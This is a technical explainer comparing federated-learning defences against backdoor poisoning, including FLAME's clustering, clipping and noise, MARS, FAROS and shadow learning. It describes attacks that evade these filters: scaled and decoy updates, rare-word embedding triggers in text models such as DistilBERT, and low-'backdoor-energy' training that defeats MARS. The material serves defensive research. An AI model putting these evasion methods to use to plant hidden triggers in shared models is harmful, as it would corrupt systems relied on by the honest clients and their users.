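The libraries have an option that admits more honest updates. If the user sets cluster_selection_epsilon to a distance, the code keeps all updates that join the main group within that distance, instead of stopping at the first majority. But the server would then have to choose the distance, and one reason to use HDBSCAN is to avoid such a choice. Honest updates vary more in some tasks than in others, so one distance is unlikely to suit them all.

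### What the filter kept in tests

Nguyen and colleagues report how well each defence filtered updates under the constrain-and-scale attack. They define the true positive rate (TPR) as the fraction of rejected updates that are malicious, which is usually called precision, and the true negative rate (TNR) as the fraction of admitted updates that are honest. Neither definition is standard, so the table describes the two measures instead of using these names. It also includes Adaptive Federated Averaging (AFA), another defence that tries to separate honest from malicious updates.

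| Defence | Reddit: rejected that were malicious | Reddit: admitted that were honest | CIFAR-10: rejected that were malicious | CIFAR-10: admitted that were honest | Smart home: rejected that were malicious | Smart home: admitted that were honest |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Krum | 9.1% | 0% | 8.2% | 0% | 24.2% | 0% |
| FoolsGold | 100% | 100% | 0% | 90.0% | 32.7% | 84.4% |
| Auror | 0% | 90.0% | 0% | 90.0% | 0% | 70.2% |
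| AFA | 0% | 88.9% | 100% | 100% | 4.5% | 69.2% |
| FLAME | 22.2% | 100% | 23.8% | 86.2% | 59.5% | 100% |

On Reddit, FLAME caught all the malicious updates, since every update it admitted was honest. Its true positive rate is only 22.2% because this version of the measure also falls when honest updates are rejected, and FLAME rejected many of them. An ordinary true positive rate of 22.2% would mean that it missed more than three quarters of the malicious updates.

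Krum's results can be used to estimate how many honest clients FLAME dropped. Krum admits one update, so with 100 clients it rejects 99. On Reddit, 9.1% of those 99 updates were malicious, which is 9. The update Krum admitted was also malicious, so there were 10 malicious clients. Those 10 made up 22.2% of FLAME's rejected updates, so FLAME rejected 45 and admitted 55. The same calculation for the smart-home data gives 25 malicious clients, with 42 updates rejected and 58 admitted. FLAME therefore dropped 35 of 90 honest clients on Reddit and 17 of 75 on the smart-home data.

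In the smart-home test with several backdoors, FLAME admitted 58 of the 60 honest clients. It had also admitted 58 when there were 75, which is consistent with a rule that stops at the first majority.

The CIFAR-10 results do not fit the setup that Nguyen and colleagues describe, with 100 clients, 20% of them malicious. In that setup, FLAME's two percentages would mean that it admitted only 38 updates, but the rule requires at least 51. The percentages may be averages over several rounds, or this test may have used a different malicious share. Either way, FLAME admitted some malicious updates on CIFAR-10, and the backdoor success rate was still 0% after clipping and noise.

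Other filters sometimes did better than FLAME. FoolsGold separated malicious from honest clients perfectly on Reddit, and AFA did so on CIFAR-10, where each client had a random selection of images. Each failed on the other two datasets. Auror rejected no malicious clients on any of the three, and its figures for the smart-home data imply that it rejected 16 honest ones.

Wan and colleagues' tests support the view that FLAME keeps only a bare majority of updates. With 20 clients per round, four of them malicious, FLAME usually rejected all the malicious clients and 31.25% of the honest ones, or 5 out of 16. That left 11 clients, which is exactly n/2 + 1 for n = 20. The rejection rates correspond to an average of 11 admitted updates in all nine combinations of three attacks and three datasets, including those in which FLAME failed to stop the attack.

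Rejecting so many honest clients did not greatly harm the overall model. On CIFAR-10 under model replacement, FLAME's accuracy was 84.9%, compared with 85.2% for MARS, which rejected no honest clients. Nguyen and colleagues ran FLAME with only honest clients on six types of smart-home device. The model needed an average of 1.67 more rounds, and at most four more, to reach 99% of the accuracy it had without the defence. These averages do not show whether the server keeps rejecting the same clients, which would then have little influence on the model.

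If the filter admits malicious updates, rejecting many honest ones helps the attacker by increasing the malicious share. Wan and colleagues tested 3DFed, an attack that detects whether the server has accepted its updates and adapts. On MNIST, a dataset of handwritten digits, FLAME admitted all four malicious updates and only seven honest ones. This raised the malicious share from 20% to 36%, and the backdoor success rate was 91.4%, compared with 77.2% under plain averaging. On CIFAR-100, a dataset of photographs in 100 classes, FLAME rejected all the malicious updates from the same attack.

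### Whole models or updates

FLAME's algorithm and its formula for cosine distance use the whole models that clients return, and scaling an update changes the direction of the whole model. However, Nguyen and colleagues write that FLAME measures angles between updates, and that scaling an update therefore has no effect on clustering.

Client i returns Wᵢ = G + uᵢ, the global model plus its update. If G is much longer than the updates, all the returned models point in nearly the same direction as G. The angle θ between two of them, in radians, is then approximately the distance between their tips divided by the length of G:

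θ ≈ |uᵢ − uⱼ| / |G|.

For a small angle, 1 − cos θ ≈ θ²/2, so

d(Wᵢ, Wⱼ) ≈ |uᵢ − uⱼ|² / (2|G|²).

Only the part of uᵢ − uⱼ perpendicular to G affects the cosine distance, but in a model with millions of weights this is normally almost all of it. Since G is the same for every pair, the cosine distance between whole models is approximately a constant times the squared Euclidean distance between updates, which Krum also uses. The constant doesn't affect FLAME's clustering, which depends only on the order of the distances.

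In the seven-client example, suppose the model has a third weight of 100 that no client changes, while the other two start at 0. Then |G| = 100. The distance between the whole models of A and B is about 0.02 / 20,000 = 0.000001, and between those of A and Y it is about 10.21 / 20,000 = 0.0005, or 510 times as much. When the distances were measured between updates, Y was only 2.6 times as far from A as B was. HDBSCAN now links A, B, C and D first, and these four are already a majority, so the server drops Y as well as X and E.

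Comparing whole models therefore makes scaled-up updates easier to catch, although Nguyen and colleagues' reason for using cosine distance no longer applies. This comparison also makes short updates look less suspicious. For example, two honest updates of length 1 at right angles to each other have a squared distance of 2. A malicious update of length 0.2 at right angles to both has a squared distance of only 1.04 from each. It is closer to the honest updates than they are to each other, even though its direction is just as different.

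FLAME's algorithm and formula both compare whole models, so its experiments probably did too. Someone who follows the text and compares updates will build a different filter. A test of FLAME is hard to interpret unless the testers say which filter they used.

### Looking for signs of a backdoor inside the model

A malicious update does not have to point in an unusual direction. When Wan and colleagues examined updates from 3DFed, the cosine similarity between malicious and honest updates was about −0.08. Two honest clients differed more from each other, with a similarity of −0.54, while another honest pair had a similarity of 0.77. Any limit on direction that removed the malicious updates would also have removed honest ones.

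*DeepSight* (Rieger, Nguyen and colleagues, 2022), which shares several authors with FLAME, uses a model's internal structure and outputs to infer what kind of data it was trained on. The paper argues that filtering out unusual models also excludes honest clients with unusual data, so the global model works poorly for those people. *DeepSight* instead groups clients whose training data seem similar and rejects groups that appear to contain poisoned models. It also uses clipping to limit the effect of any poisoned model that the filter misses.

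MARS examines single neurons, the units that make up a network's layers. A backdoor must make some neurons respond strongly to the trigger. Wan and colleagues define a neuron's backdoor energy as how much adding the trigger to an input changes the neuron's output, on average. The server cannot measure this because it has neither the trigger nor the clients' data. Instead, it uses the neuron's Lipschitz constant, which it can calculate from the weights. This constant is the most the neuron's output can change per unit of change in its input.

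Wan and colleagues justify this with an upper bound. A neuron's backdoor energy is at most the product of its Lipschitz constant, those of the earlier layers, and the average size of the change the trigger makes to an input. Within a layer, only the neuron's own constant differs. The bound limits how strongly a neuron could react to a trigger, but its actual reaction may be weaker. A neuron can also have a high constant for ordinary reasons, so the method depends on backdoored models having larger constants in practice.

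For each returned model, the server puts the highest 5% of values in every layer into one list. It then divides the lists into two groups with k-means, using the Wasserstein distance instead of the usual straight-line distance. The Wasserstein distance ignores the order of the values, which should not matter because different malicious models may have their high values in different neurons. For two lists of equal length, it is the average absolute difference between corresponding values after sorting both lists. Wan and colleagues illustrate this with [1, 2, 3, 4, 5] and [5, 5, 3, 2, 2] as two backdoored models and [1, 1, 1, 1, 1] as an honest one. The Wasserstein distance is 0.4 between the backdoored models and at least 2 from either of them to the honest one. By straight-line distance, the first backdoored model would be closer to the honest one than to the other backdoored one.

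The server keeps the group with lower values even if that group is smaller, so MARS does not need an honest majority. If the distance between the groups is below a set threshold, the server keeps both, on the assumption that there is no attack. The table shows backdoor success rates on CIFAR-10, where a rate of about 10% means that the attack failed.

| Defence | Model replacement | CerP | 3DFed |
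|---|---|---|---|
| Plain averaging | 99.7% | 93.7% | 96.8% |
| Multi-Krum | 9.7% | 10.0% | 97.3% |
| FoolsGold | 9.7% | 91.0% | 96.3% |
| DeepSight | 99.9% | 74.2% | 98.9% |
| FLAME | 8.7% | 10.6% | 97.5% |
| MARS | 9.4% | 10.0% | 9.9% |

MARS rejected every malicious client in all nine combinations of attack and dataset. It rejected no honest clients except under 3DFed on MNIST, where it rejected 3.6% of them. It kept the backdoor success rate at 11.4% on CIFAR-10 when 95% of clients were malicious. 3DFed sends decoys, so these results show that two groups can be enough if the server compares something closely related to the backdoor.

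The results for the older defences are less certain. Clipping should greatly weaken model replacement, so a 99.9% success rate against DeepSight is surprising. Wan and colleagues mention only the filter in their summary of FLAME. Nguyen and colleagues had already objected when another team reported defeating FLAME after implementing only its clustering. The figures for which clients FLAME rejected are still informative, but the backdoor success rates reported against it may not apply to the complete defence.

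MARS also reports a weakness in its own defense. Training malicious models to keep their backdoor energy low gave the malicious group lower values than the honest one, so the server rejected almost all the honest clients and admitted every malicious one. Accuracy fell to 10% and the backdoor success rate was 100%. Keeping the larger group instead of the group with lower values stopped the attack at every strength tested, but it brings back the need for an honest majority, which FLAME also has.

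### Adjusting the filter in each round

*FAROS* (Hu, Hu and colleagues, 2026), which builds on an earlier defence called Scope, still compares directions but first exaggerates the differences between updates. The server normalises the updates and raises the size of each entry to a power φ, keeping its sign. With φ = 2, entries of 0.9 and 0.3 become 0.81 and 0.09, so the larger goes from three times the smaller to nine times. If a backdoor depends on a few large changes, this makes them stand out.

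Scope uses the same φ in every round. Hu and colleagues argue that a high value makes honest clients with unusual data look malicious, while a low value misses subtle backdoors. FAROS sets

φ = 1 + (φ_max − 1) · exp(−k · D),

where D is the variance of the updates' cosine distances from their average, and φ_max and k are constants that the operator chooses. If the updates agree closely, D is near 0 and φ is near its maximum. If they are widely scattered, φ approaches 1, which leaves the entries almost unchanged.

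The server then finds a small core of clients whose updates have the lowest total distance to all the others. It averages their updates and admits a fixed number of clients whose updates are closest to that average. Scope starts from a single update, so one bad choice can cause the filter to select the wrong clients.

In tests with 200 clients, 20 of them in each round, FAROS had lower backdoor success rates than Scope in all six combinations of attack and dataset. Against model replacement on CIFAR-10, FAROS's rate was 0.5%, compared with 1.6% for Scope and 65.2% for plain averaging. The largest improvement over Scope was on EMNIST, another set of handwritten digits, where an attack that uses rare inputs as triggers succeeded 3.8% of the time with FAROS and 16.1% with Scope.

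Some of these figures are unreliable because the paper's text and tables disagree. For the same attack on CIFAR-10, the table gives FAROS a backdoor success rate of 2.67% and the text gives 4.67%. Both are below Scope's 5.12%, but the size of the improvement is uncertain. In a separate test against this attack, each of the two new parts alone did worse than Scope, and only the combination did better.

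Hu and colleagues did not compare FAROS with FLAME. The dispersion D has no fixed meaning, since honest updates can be very similar when there is no attack and vary widely when people's data differ. D also includes malicious updates, so an attacker can make the filter less sensitive by sending a few scattered decoy updates.

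## Setting the clipping bound

In the seven-client example, clustering left one malicious update, Y, for the clipping step to shorten. The server compares the length of each admitted update u with the clipping bound S and replaces u with

u_clipped = u · min(1, S / |u|).

Clipping leaves a client update u unchanged if its length |u| is at most the bound S. If |u| is greater than S, clipping multiplies every entry by S/|u|, which reduces the length to S.

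Instead of clipping updates longer than S, a server could reject them. Sun and colleagues pointed out that the two are equivalent against an attacker who knows the bound, because the attacker will keep its update within it. They affect honest clients very differently, because a clipped update still moves the model in the client's direction, though less strongly, while a rejected update contributes nothing to the round. A server that rejected every update longer than the median would lose about half of them in every round.

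### Early tests with fixed bounds

The 2019 tests by Sun and colleagues used EMNIST digits written by 3,383 people, with about 100 images from each. Each person was one client, and the server picked 30 clients per round. The attacker wanted the model to classify sevens in certain people's handwriting as ones. Honest clients could hold correctly labelled examples of the same sevens, so their training worked against the backdoor.

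In the main test of clipping, Sun and colleagues included exactly one malicious client in every round, or 3.3% of the participants. The attacker knew the bound and trained its model so that its update, after scaling, would just fit within it. They tried bounds of 3, 5 and 10. In most rounds, 90% of honest updates were shorter than 2, so all three bounds left nearly all honest updates unclipped. A bound of 3 stopped the attack with almost no effect on main-task accuracy, but a bound of 5 was too loose to stop it.

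They then kept the bound of 5 and added a little random noise to each weight, which weakened the backdoor further without hurting accuracy much. The amount of noise is uncertain because the paper's text gives 0.025 as the variance, while a figure caption gives it as the standard deviation. A variance of 0.025 corresponds to a standard deviation of 0.16, about six times the caption's value.

The attack's success also depended heavily on the share of clients the attacker controlled. Sun and colleagues compared the attacker who was present in every round with one who controlled 0.33% of clients and appeared once every ten rounds, and concluded that the backdoor becomes less successful when the share falls below 1%. The backdoor was also harder to plant when the attacker targeted the handwriting of more people, up to 50, because the model then had more exceptions to learn.

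Sun and colleagues acknowledged that they had no method for choosing the bound or the noise level. Their only evidence that a bound of 3 worked was the backdoor's success rate, which an operator cannot measure.

*RoFL* repeated the digit task with the same numbers of clients but a different network and stronger attackers. One of its three attacks simulates several future rounds of honest training to find an update that will survive them. A bound of 4 stopped an attacker who took part in only one round. Against a malicious client in every round, a bound of 1 worked with hardly any loss of accuracy, while a bound of 10 was too loose and a bound of 0.1 slowed training unnecessarily. The three attacks performed about equally unless the bound was too loose.

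### Why a fixed bound ages

A fixed clipping bound becomes looser during training because honest updates shrink. Nguyen and colleagues measured this decline on all three of their main datasets. Suppose the server fixes the bound S at 3 when honest updates have a length of about 2. A malicious update can then be 1.5 times as long as an honest one. If honest updates later shrink to 0.5, a malicious update can be six times as long. A bound of 0.75 would restore the original ratio, but in the early rounds it would have cut honest updates to less than half their length.

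How long a fixed bound stays suitable depends on the task. *RoFL* also tested a bound of 1.5 times the current median update length. During training, this bound ranged from 0.24 to 0.86 on the digits, a factor of 3.6, but only from 1.96 to 2.81 on CIFAR-10. A well-chosen fixed bound would therefore have stayed suitable for much longer on CIFAR-10. RoFL's server cannot see the lengths, but the clients can report them. The server does not have to verify the reports, because the median remains usable as long as only a minority are false.

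Work on privacy reached the median by another route. Differential privacy, which limits how much any one person's data can affect a model, also requires clipping. Andrew, Thakkar and colleagues (2019), in *Differentially Private Learning with Adaptive Clipping*, found that typical update lengths ranged from 0.22 to 135 across six tasks, so no single number could serve as a default. In their method, each client reports only whether its update is longer than the current bound C. If b is the fraction of clients at or below the bound, the server sets

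C_new = C · exp(−0.2 · (b − 0.5)).

If 70% of updates are within the clipping bound, b − 0.5 is 0.2 and the bound falls by about 4%. The bound stops changing when it equals the median update length, with half of the updates below it. The server needs only the number of clients whose updates are within the bound, and it adds a little noise to that count for privacy.

On five of the six tasks, clipping to the median did about as well as the best fixed bound that Andrew and colleagues could find afterwards. The exception was a task on posts from the programming site Stack Overflow, where the median scored 51.5% and the best fixed bound 56.1%. These tests show that clipping about half of the updates often does little harm to performance when all clients are honest, but they included no attackers and so did not measure whether it stops a backdoor.

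*An Adaptive Differentially Private Federated Learning Framework* (2026) uses the median length of one round's client updates as the clipping bound for the next, so the server can announce the bound before clients start training. Because the bound lags by one round, it is slightly looser than the current median when updates are getting shorter.

A fixed bound can still be useful. *Federated Learning of Gboard Language Models with Differential Privacy* (2023) reports that the estimated median stabilized while a British English model for Google's keyboard was training, so the engineers could fix the bound at 5. A fixed bound gave similar or slightly better accuracy and was more reliable in large rounds. But they had used the adaptive method to find the value 5, and their aim was privacy. For privacy, setting the bound somewhat above the lengths of honest updates mainly adds noise, while in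 a defence against attackers it also lets larger malicious updates through.

### The median rule and its proof

FLAME sets its clipping bound S to the median length of all n updates. As long as most clients are honest, S lies between the lengths of the shortest and longest honest updates.

Here is a proof for an odd number of clients, n = 2k + 1. The median, S, is the (k + 1)th shortest length, so at least k + 1 updates have length S or less, and at least k + 1 have length S or more. With an honest majority, at most k clients are malicious, so each of these groups contains at least one honest update. S therefore lies between the lengths of these two honest updates, whatever the malicious clients send.

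When the number of clients is even, n = 2k, the median S is halfway between the kth and (k + 1)th shortest update lengths. If a majority of clients are honest, at most k − 1 are malicious, so the k shortest updates include at least one honest update, and so do the k longest. S therefore lies between the lengths of two honest updates.

The server includes the rejected updates when it computes the median norm, because the proof requires an honest majority and the admitted set may not have one. If 40 of 100 clients are malicious and all 40 end up in an admitted set of 51, they can push the median of that set as high as they like. They can't do this to the median over all 100 clients, because there they are a minority.

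The attacker can move S a long way within the range of honest lengths. If the 40 malicious clients all send very long updates, S falls between the 50th and 51st shortest of the 60 honest lengths, so only ten honest updates are longer. If they all send very short ones, S falls between the 10th and 11th shortest, and the server clips up to 50 honest updates. With 49 malicious clients, the attacker can raise S to between the two longest honest lengths. This is only slightly higher if honest lengths are similar, but can be much higher if a few honest clients send very long updates. Moving S also changes the amount of noise that FLAME adds.

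*Practical Framework for Privacy-Preserving and Byzantine-robust Federated Learning* (2025) uses the same median and adds a second, smaller bound equal to the length of the shortest update. The proof does not extend to the second bound, because a single malicious client can make it almost zero by sending a near-zero update.

### Clipping the seven updates

The seven lengths in the example, from shortest to longest, are 0.85, 0.92, 0.92, 1.005, 1.10, 1.58 and 4.18. The median is the fourth, so the clipping bound S is 1.005. The two malicious updates are the longest, and they raise the bound from 0.92, the median of the five honest lengths.

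Clustering admitted A, B, C, D and Y. The server multiplies Y by 1.005 / 4.18 = 0.24, which turns (4.0, 1.2) into about (0.96, 0.29). It also shortens C from 1.10 to 1.005. The admitted updates then average about (0.93, 0.18), compared with (1.07, 0.60) for all seven updates with no defence.

The average of the five honest updates is (0.80, 0.30). The undefended result is 0.40 away from it, and the defended result is 0.18 away. Most of the remaining distance comes from losing E, the honest client with unusual data, since Y now looks much like the other admitted updates. If the server had skipped clustering and clipped all seven updates, it would have kept both E and X, and the average would have been (0.65, 0.39), which is also 0.18 away from the honest average.

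### Comparing fixed bounds with the median

Nguyen and colleagues compared several bounds on smart-home traffic, varying how much of the malicious clients' training data carried the backdoor. With a fixed bound of 0.5, the backdoor success rate and main-task accuracy were both 0%. With a fixed bound of 10, the backdoor success rate was 100% whenever at least 35% of the malicious clients' data was poisoned. With the median as the bound, the backdoor success rate stayed at 0% throughout and accuracy remained high. They also tried half the median and 1.5 times the median, and concluded that the median gave the best balance between security and accuracy.

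The two fixed bounds differ by a factor of 20, and a bound between them might have worked, but the experiment shows that a bound that is too high or too low can fail badly. The median itself is not always the best choice either. In *RoFL*, a bound of 1.5 times the median stopped the attacks on common inputs without slowing training.

Clipping to the median can also pull the model away from the best solution for the honest clients on average. Suppose the best value of a weight is −1 for two honest clients and 2 for a third, and each client sends the difference between its best value and the current one. Plain averaging settles at 0. With the weight at 0, the updates are −1, −1 and 2, and their median length is 1. The server shortens the 2 to 1, so the average becomes −1/3 and the weight starts to fall. This repeats in later rounds until the weight reaches −1, which is the best value for two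 clients, and the third has no influence.

*Understanding Practical Optimization in Machine Learning* (2026) shows by example that clipping at any fixed quantile, such as the median, can leave a bias that persists however long training continues. Changing the quantile over time can control this bias. In FLAME, however, raising the quantile above the median would make the bound safe only against a smaller share of malicious clients. If the server used the 75th percentile, an attacker with a little over 25% of the clients could set the bound.

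### How far clipped updates can move the model

Suppose the admitted set contains L updates, m of them malicious. After clipping, each malicious update v₁, …, v_m has length at most S. The length of a sum is never greater than the sum of the lengths, so

|v₁ + … + v_m| / L ≤ (|v₁| + … + |v_m|) / L ≤ mS / L.

The malicious clients can therefore move one round's average by at most mS/L, compared with a round in which they sent updates of zero. They reach this limit only if their updates all have length S and point the same way. The difference can be up to twice as large compared with a round in which the server dropped their updates, because dropping them also gives the honest updates more weight.

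In Sun and colleagues' test, m was 1 and L was 30, so bounds of 3, 5 and 10 limited the attacker to 0.10, 0.17 and 0.33 per round. The attack failed at 0.10 and succeeded at 0.17. In the seven-client example, the limit is 1.005 / 5 = 0.20, and Y would have contributed 0.84 without clipping.

Clipping becomes less effective as the number of malicious clients grows, as *RoFL* found with its bound of 1.5 times the median. On the digits, an attack on common inputs had almost no success when up to 6.6% of the clients in a round were malicious, but more than 50% success at 26.7%. On CIFAR-10, the success rate passed 50% when half of the clients were malicious. With so many malicious clients, the attacker hardly needs to scale updates, since training on poisoned data without altering the update came fairly close to the strongest attack.

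Clustering can increase the maximum distance that malicious clients can move the model. If 20 of 100 clients are malicious and the server averages all the updates after clipping them to norm S, those clients can move the model by at most 0.20S. If clustering admits only 51 clients and all 20 malicious ones are among them, the maximum rises to 20/51 of S, or 0.39S. With an admitted set of this size, clustering has to reject at least 10 of the 20 malicious clients to avoid increasing the attacker's influence.

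These limits apply to a single round. Over T rounds with bounds S₁, …, S_T, the attacker can move the model by at most

(m / L) · (S₁ + S₂ + … + S_T),

if m and L stay the same and all the pushes go the same way. One malicious client in an admitted set of 51 can move the model by only 0.02S in one round, but by almost 10S in 500 rounds if S is constant. If S instead falls by 1% per round, the sum in brackets never exceeds 100 times S₁, and the total stays below 2S₁. The median rule therefore limits slow attacks as long as honest updates keep shrinking. That may not hold for a system that has to keep learning from new data.

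Honest clients can undo the small changes that clipped malicious updates make if their own data contradict the backdoor. In *RoFL*'s tests with a malicious client in every round, a backdoor for common inputs, such as ordinary sevens, stayed below 10% success throughout training. A backdoor for rare inputs, such as sevens written in the European style, reached 50% after 75 rounds. On CIFAR-10, where the rare inputs were photographs of one airline's planes, reaching 50% took 500 rounds. A backdoor for common images with an artificial pattern added worked like one for rare inputs, because honest clients have no images with the pattern.

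### When training never stops

In *Towards a Defense Against Backdoor Attacks in Continual Federated Learning*, Wang, Hayase and colleagues (2022) followed this accumulation for much longer, training a model on EMNIST for 12,000 rounds with 50 clients per round, 3% of them malicious. The malicious clients labelled sevens with a small black square as ones but otherwise followed the protocol, so they did not scale their updates. Every existing defence they tested, including clipping with noise and FLAME, kept the backdoor out for a while, but missed a small part of the attack in each round, and the success rate eventually approached 100%. They call this *backdoor leakage*.

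A higher malicious share makes leakage faster. The table shows backdoor success rates after 1,200 rounds.

| Defence | EMNIST, 15% malicious | EMNIST, 45% malicious | CIFAR-10, 15% malicious | CIFAR-10, 45% malicious |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clipping and noise | 100% | 100% | 91.4% | 93.4% |
| FLAME | 100% | 100% | 93.3% | 93.3% |
| Shadow learning | 0.7% | 5.0% | 1.4% | 18.7% |

The fixed clipping bound in these tests was 3, and FLAME used a noise factor of 0.001, the value Nguyen and colleagues chose for images. The results differ sharply from the 0% they report for FLAME on CIFAR-10. The attacks and networks were different, and at least some of Nguyen and colleagues' CIFAR-10 results come from a round near the end of training, which cannot show a slow build-up.

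Shadow learning, Wang and colleagues' own defence, relies on the time a model needs to learn a backdoor. With 3% malicious clients on EMNIST, the model reached 99% main-task accuracy while the backdoor success rate was still at most 1%. Stopping training then would give a clean model, but one that could not adapt to new data. With 25% malicious clients, the model learned the backdoor faster than the main task, so stopping early was not enough.

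The server therefore trains two models:

1. The *backbone* learns from all clients in every round without any defence. It keeps up with new data but also acquires the backdoor.
2. The *shadow model* starts from random weights, learns only from clients that pass a filter, and stops as soon as its accuracy levels off. The filter reduces the malicious share enough for early stopping to work.
3. For each input, the server first uses the backbone. If the answer is the label that the attacker is thought to want, the server uses the shadow model's answer instead.
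4. When the data for that label change noticeably, the server trains a new shadow model.

This method requires more information than FLAME does. The server needs some idea of which label the attacker wants, although the method still worked on EMNIST when the server could rule out only one of the ten labels. Clients must also send averages of the network's internal outputs for their examples of the suspected label. A version that used averages over all of a client's data did nearly as well when clients had similar data. But when each client had one person's handwriting and 15% of clients were malicious, the backdoor succeeded 57% of the time against this version, compared with 3% against the standard one.

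### Backdoors that need little length

Clipping limits an update's total length, but an attacker can still choose which parameters to change. *Backdoor Attacks in Federated Learning by Rare Embeddings and Gradient Ensembling* (Yoo and Kwak, 2022) tested a backdoor in text classifiers. These models represent each word in their vocabulary by a list of numbers, called an embedding. Honest clients rarely change the embedding of a word that does not occur in their texts. If the trigger is such a word, the attacker can confine the backdoor to that word's embedding and leave the rest of the model for the main task.

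DistilBERT has about 66 million weights, with 768 of them in each word's embedding. A change of length 0.5 spread evenly over the whole model alters each weight by 0.00006. A change of the same length confined to one word's embedding alters each of its weights by 0.018, about 300 times as much. Averaging weakens this change, but honest updates do not counteract it, and later rounds do little to reverse it.

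Yoo and Kwak tested clipping on a collection of newsgroup posts, with 100 clients of whom one was malicious. The tightest bound they found that did not reduce main-task accuracy was 0.5. Clipping at 0.5 disturbed the backdoor during training but barely changed its final success rate. Tighter bounds weakened the backdoor further but also reduced main-task accuracy. Ordinary data poisoning, which changes weights throughout the model, was much less effective under the same bound. Noise did not help much either, since an amount that noticeably harmed the main task still left a backdoor success rate of about 75%.

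Yoo and Kwak found that the server can stop the attack at realistic shares of malicious clients by taking the median of the clients' changes to each weight instead of the mean. If nine of ten clients leave a rare word's embedding almost unchanged, the median change is close to zero, however large the tenth client's change is. The backdoor still became noticeably stronger when 20% of clients were malicious. Even when they applied the median only to the embeddings, 100 rounds took four to five times as long as with ordinary averaging.

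## Choosing the noise, and how much clustering and clipping save

FLAME relies on noise to erase the backdoors that remain after clustering and clipping, but the noise also disturbs everything else the model has learned. Researchers had tried clipping and noise without clustering for several years before FLAME, usually with a large loss of accuracy.

### Clipping and noise without clustering

Bagdasaryan and colleagues tested their attack on a word-prediction model that the server trained with participant-level differential privacy, which combines clipping with noise. The server sent the clipping bound to all 1,000 clients in each round, so the attacker could scale its updates to stay just within the bound. The attack worked for some trigger sentences once 5% of the clients in a round were malicious.

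Five of the ten backdoors tested needed updates longer than the clipping bound of 15, so the noise tests used the other five. At a noise level of 0.1, the attack still succeeded 25% of the time. Clipping weakened the attack more than noise did, but settings strict enough to stop it also greatly reduced main-task accuracy.

*Local and Central Differential Privacy for Robustness and Privacy in Federated Learning* (Naseri, Hayes and De Cristofaro, 2020) compares several ways of clipping and adding noise. In central differential privacy, the server clips the updates and adds noise to their average. In local differential privacy, each client adds noise while it trains. A smaller privacy parameter ε means stronger privacy and requires more noise. The table shows results after 300 rounds, each with one malicious client out of 24 for the EMNIST digits and out of 10 for CIFAR-10.

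| Defence | EMNIST: backdoor success | EMNIST: main-task accuracy | CIFAR-10: backdoor success | CIFAR-10: main-task accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 88% | 92% | 90% | 84% |
| Clipping at 3 | 7% | 90% | not tested | not tested |
| Clipping at 5 (EMNIST) or 10 (CIFAR-10) | 37% | 90% | 26% | little changed |
| The same clipping with a little noise | 16% | about 90% | 14% | little changed |
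| Central, ε = 8 or 6 | 38% | 83% | 48% | 82% |
| Central, ε = 3 or 2.8 | 6% | 78% | 8% | 78% |
| Local, ε = 7.5 or 7 | 47% | 82% | 43% | 79% |
| Local, ε = 3 or 2.5 | 10% | 62% or 69% | 10% | 67% |

The paper gives two figures for main-task accuracy on EMNIST with the stronger local version.

Naseri and colleagues concluded that differential privacy protects against backdoors better than clipping with a little noise. In the table, this is true only of the stronger settings; the weaker ones reduced accuracy and protected less. On the digits, lowering the clipping bound from 5 to 3 protected almost as well as strong central differential privacy, and accuracy was 90% rather than 78%. An operator who only wants to stop backdoors would do better with the tighter bound, although it would not protect the clients' privacy.

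Text models were harder to defend. On Reddit posts, three backdoors succeeded 78–83% of the time without a defence. Clipping reduced this to 60–70%, and central differential privacy reduced it to 39–50%. Main-task accuracy fell from about 20% with clipping alone to 16% with central differential privacy.

Noise also helped less when there were more malicious clients. With one malicious client per round, a little noise cut the backdoor success rate on EMNIST from 37% to 16% with almost no loss of accuracy. When 50 of 100 clients were malicious, it cut the rate only from 47% to 42%, and accuracy fell from 91% to 84%.

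Another problem with local differential privacy is that malicious clients can skip the noise. When only the honest clients added noise, the backdoor became stronger than with no defence. Noise from clients can also make malicious updates harder to find. *Your Privacy My Cloak (2026)* describes an attack whose updates resemble honest updates with privacy noise, while their sum still carries the backdoor. In the paper's tests on four datasets, the attack evaded all six defences. In FLAME, the server adds the noise after filtering the updates, so the noise cannot hide a malicious update from the filter in that round.

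### FLAME's rule and the experiment behind it

Sun and colleagues had no method for choosing the noise level. FLAME sets it in proportion to the clipping bound:

σ = λS.

Nguyen and colleagues calculate λ from differential-privacy parameters, using 0.001 for images and text and 0.01 for network traffic. If the clipping bound for an image model is 2, the noise added to each weight has a standard deviation of 0.002. In their tests on images and network traffic, raising λ lowered both the backdoor success rate and main-task accuracy.

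To measure how much clustering and clipping reduce the noise needed, they trained a model to detect attacks in smart-home network traffic. In each round, 40 of the 100 clients were malicious. They tried three noise levels, given here as σ, not as a multiple of S.

| σ | Noise only: backdoor success | Noise only: main-task accuracy | With clustering: backdoor success | With clustering: main-task accuracy | With clustering and clipping: backdoor success | With clustering and clipping: main-task accuracy |
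|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 100% | 100% | 0% | 80.5% | 0% | 100% |
| 0.08 | 3.5% | 66.7% | 0% | 66.7% | 0% | 100% |
| 0.10 | 0% | 54.2% | 0% | 66.1% | 0% | 87.6% |

Noise alone removed the backdoor completely only at 0.10, where accuracy was slightly above 50%. With clustering and clipping, noise of 0.01 was enough, and accuracy was 100%. Noise of 0.08 was too little on its own, so clustering and clipping reduced the necessary noise by a factor of more than eight.

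The true factor could be much larger, because the experiment did not include a run without noise. When Nguyen and colleagues planted several backdoors on the same kind of data, again with 40 malicious clients out of 100, clustering dropped all 40. If clustering also dropped all the malicious clients in this experiment, there was no backdoor left for the noise to remove.

Nguyen and colleagues conclude that clustering and clipping each reduce the noise needed. The results support this only for clustering, which already brought the backdoor success rate to 0% at the lowest noise level. Clipping could not lower that rate further, so its measured benefit is an increase in accuracy from 80.5% to 100% at σ = 0.01.

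That benefit is hard to explain. The amount of noise was the same with and without clipping, so clipping must have helped in some other way. Noise alone at this level also left accuracy at 100%, so adding clustering lowered it by 19.5 percentage points and adding clipping restored it. Nguyen and colleagues do not explain either change. They ran this comparison on only one dataset, so the savings could be quite different for images or text.

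### How large the noise is

Each of the model's p weights receives its own random number with standard deviation λS. The squares of these numbers add up to about p(λS)², so the total length of the noise is about

λS · √p.

| Model | Weights | λ | Total length of the noise | Standard deviation along one direction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Images (CIFAR-10) | 2.7 million | 0.001 | 1.6S | 0.001S |
| Text (Reddit) | 20 million | 0.001 | 4.5S | 0.001S |
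| Network traffic | 507,000 | 0.01 | 7.1S | 0.01S |

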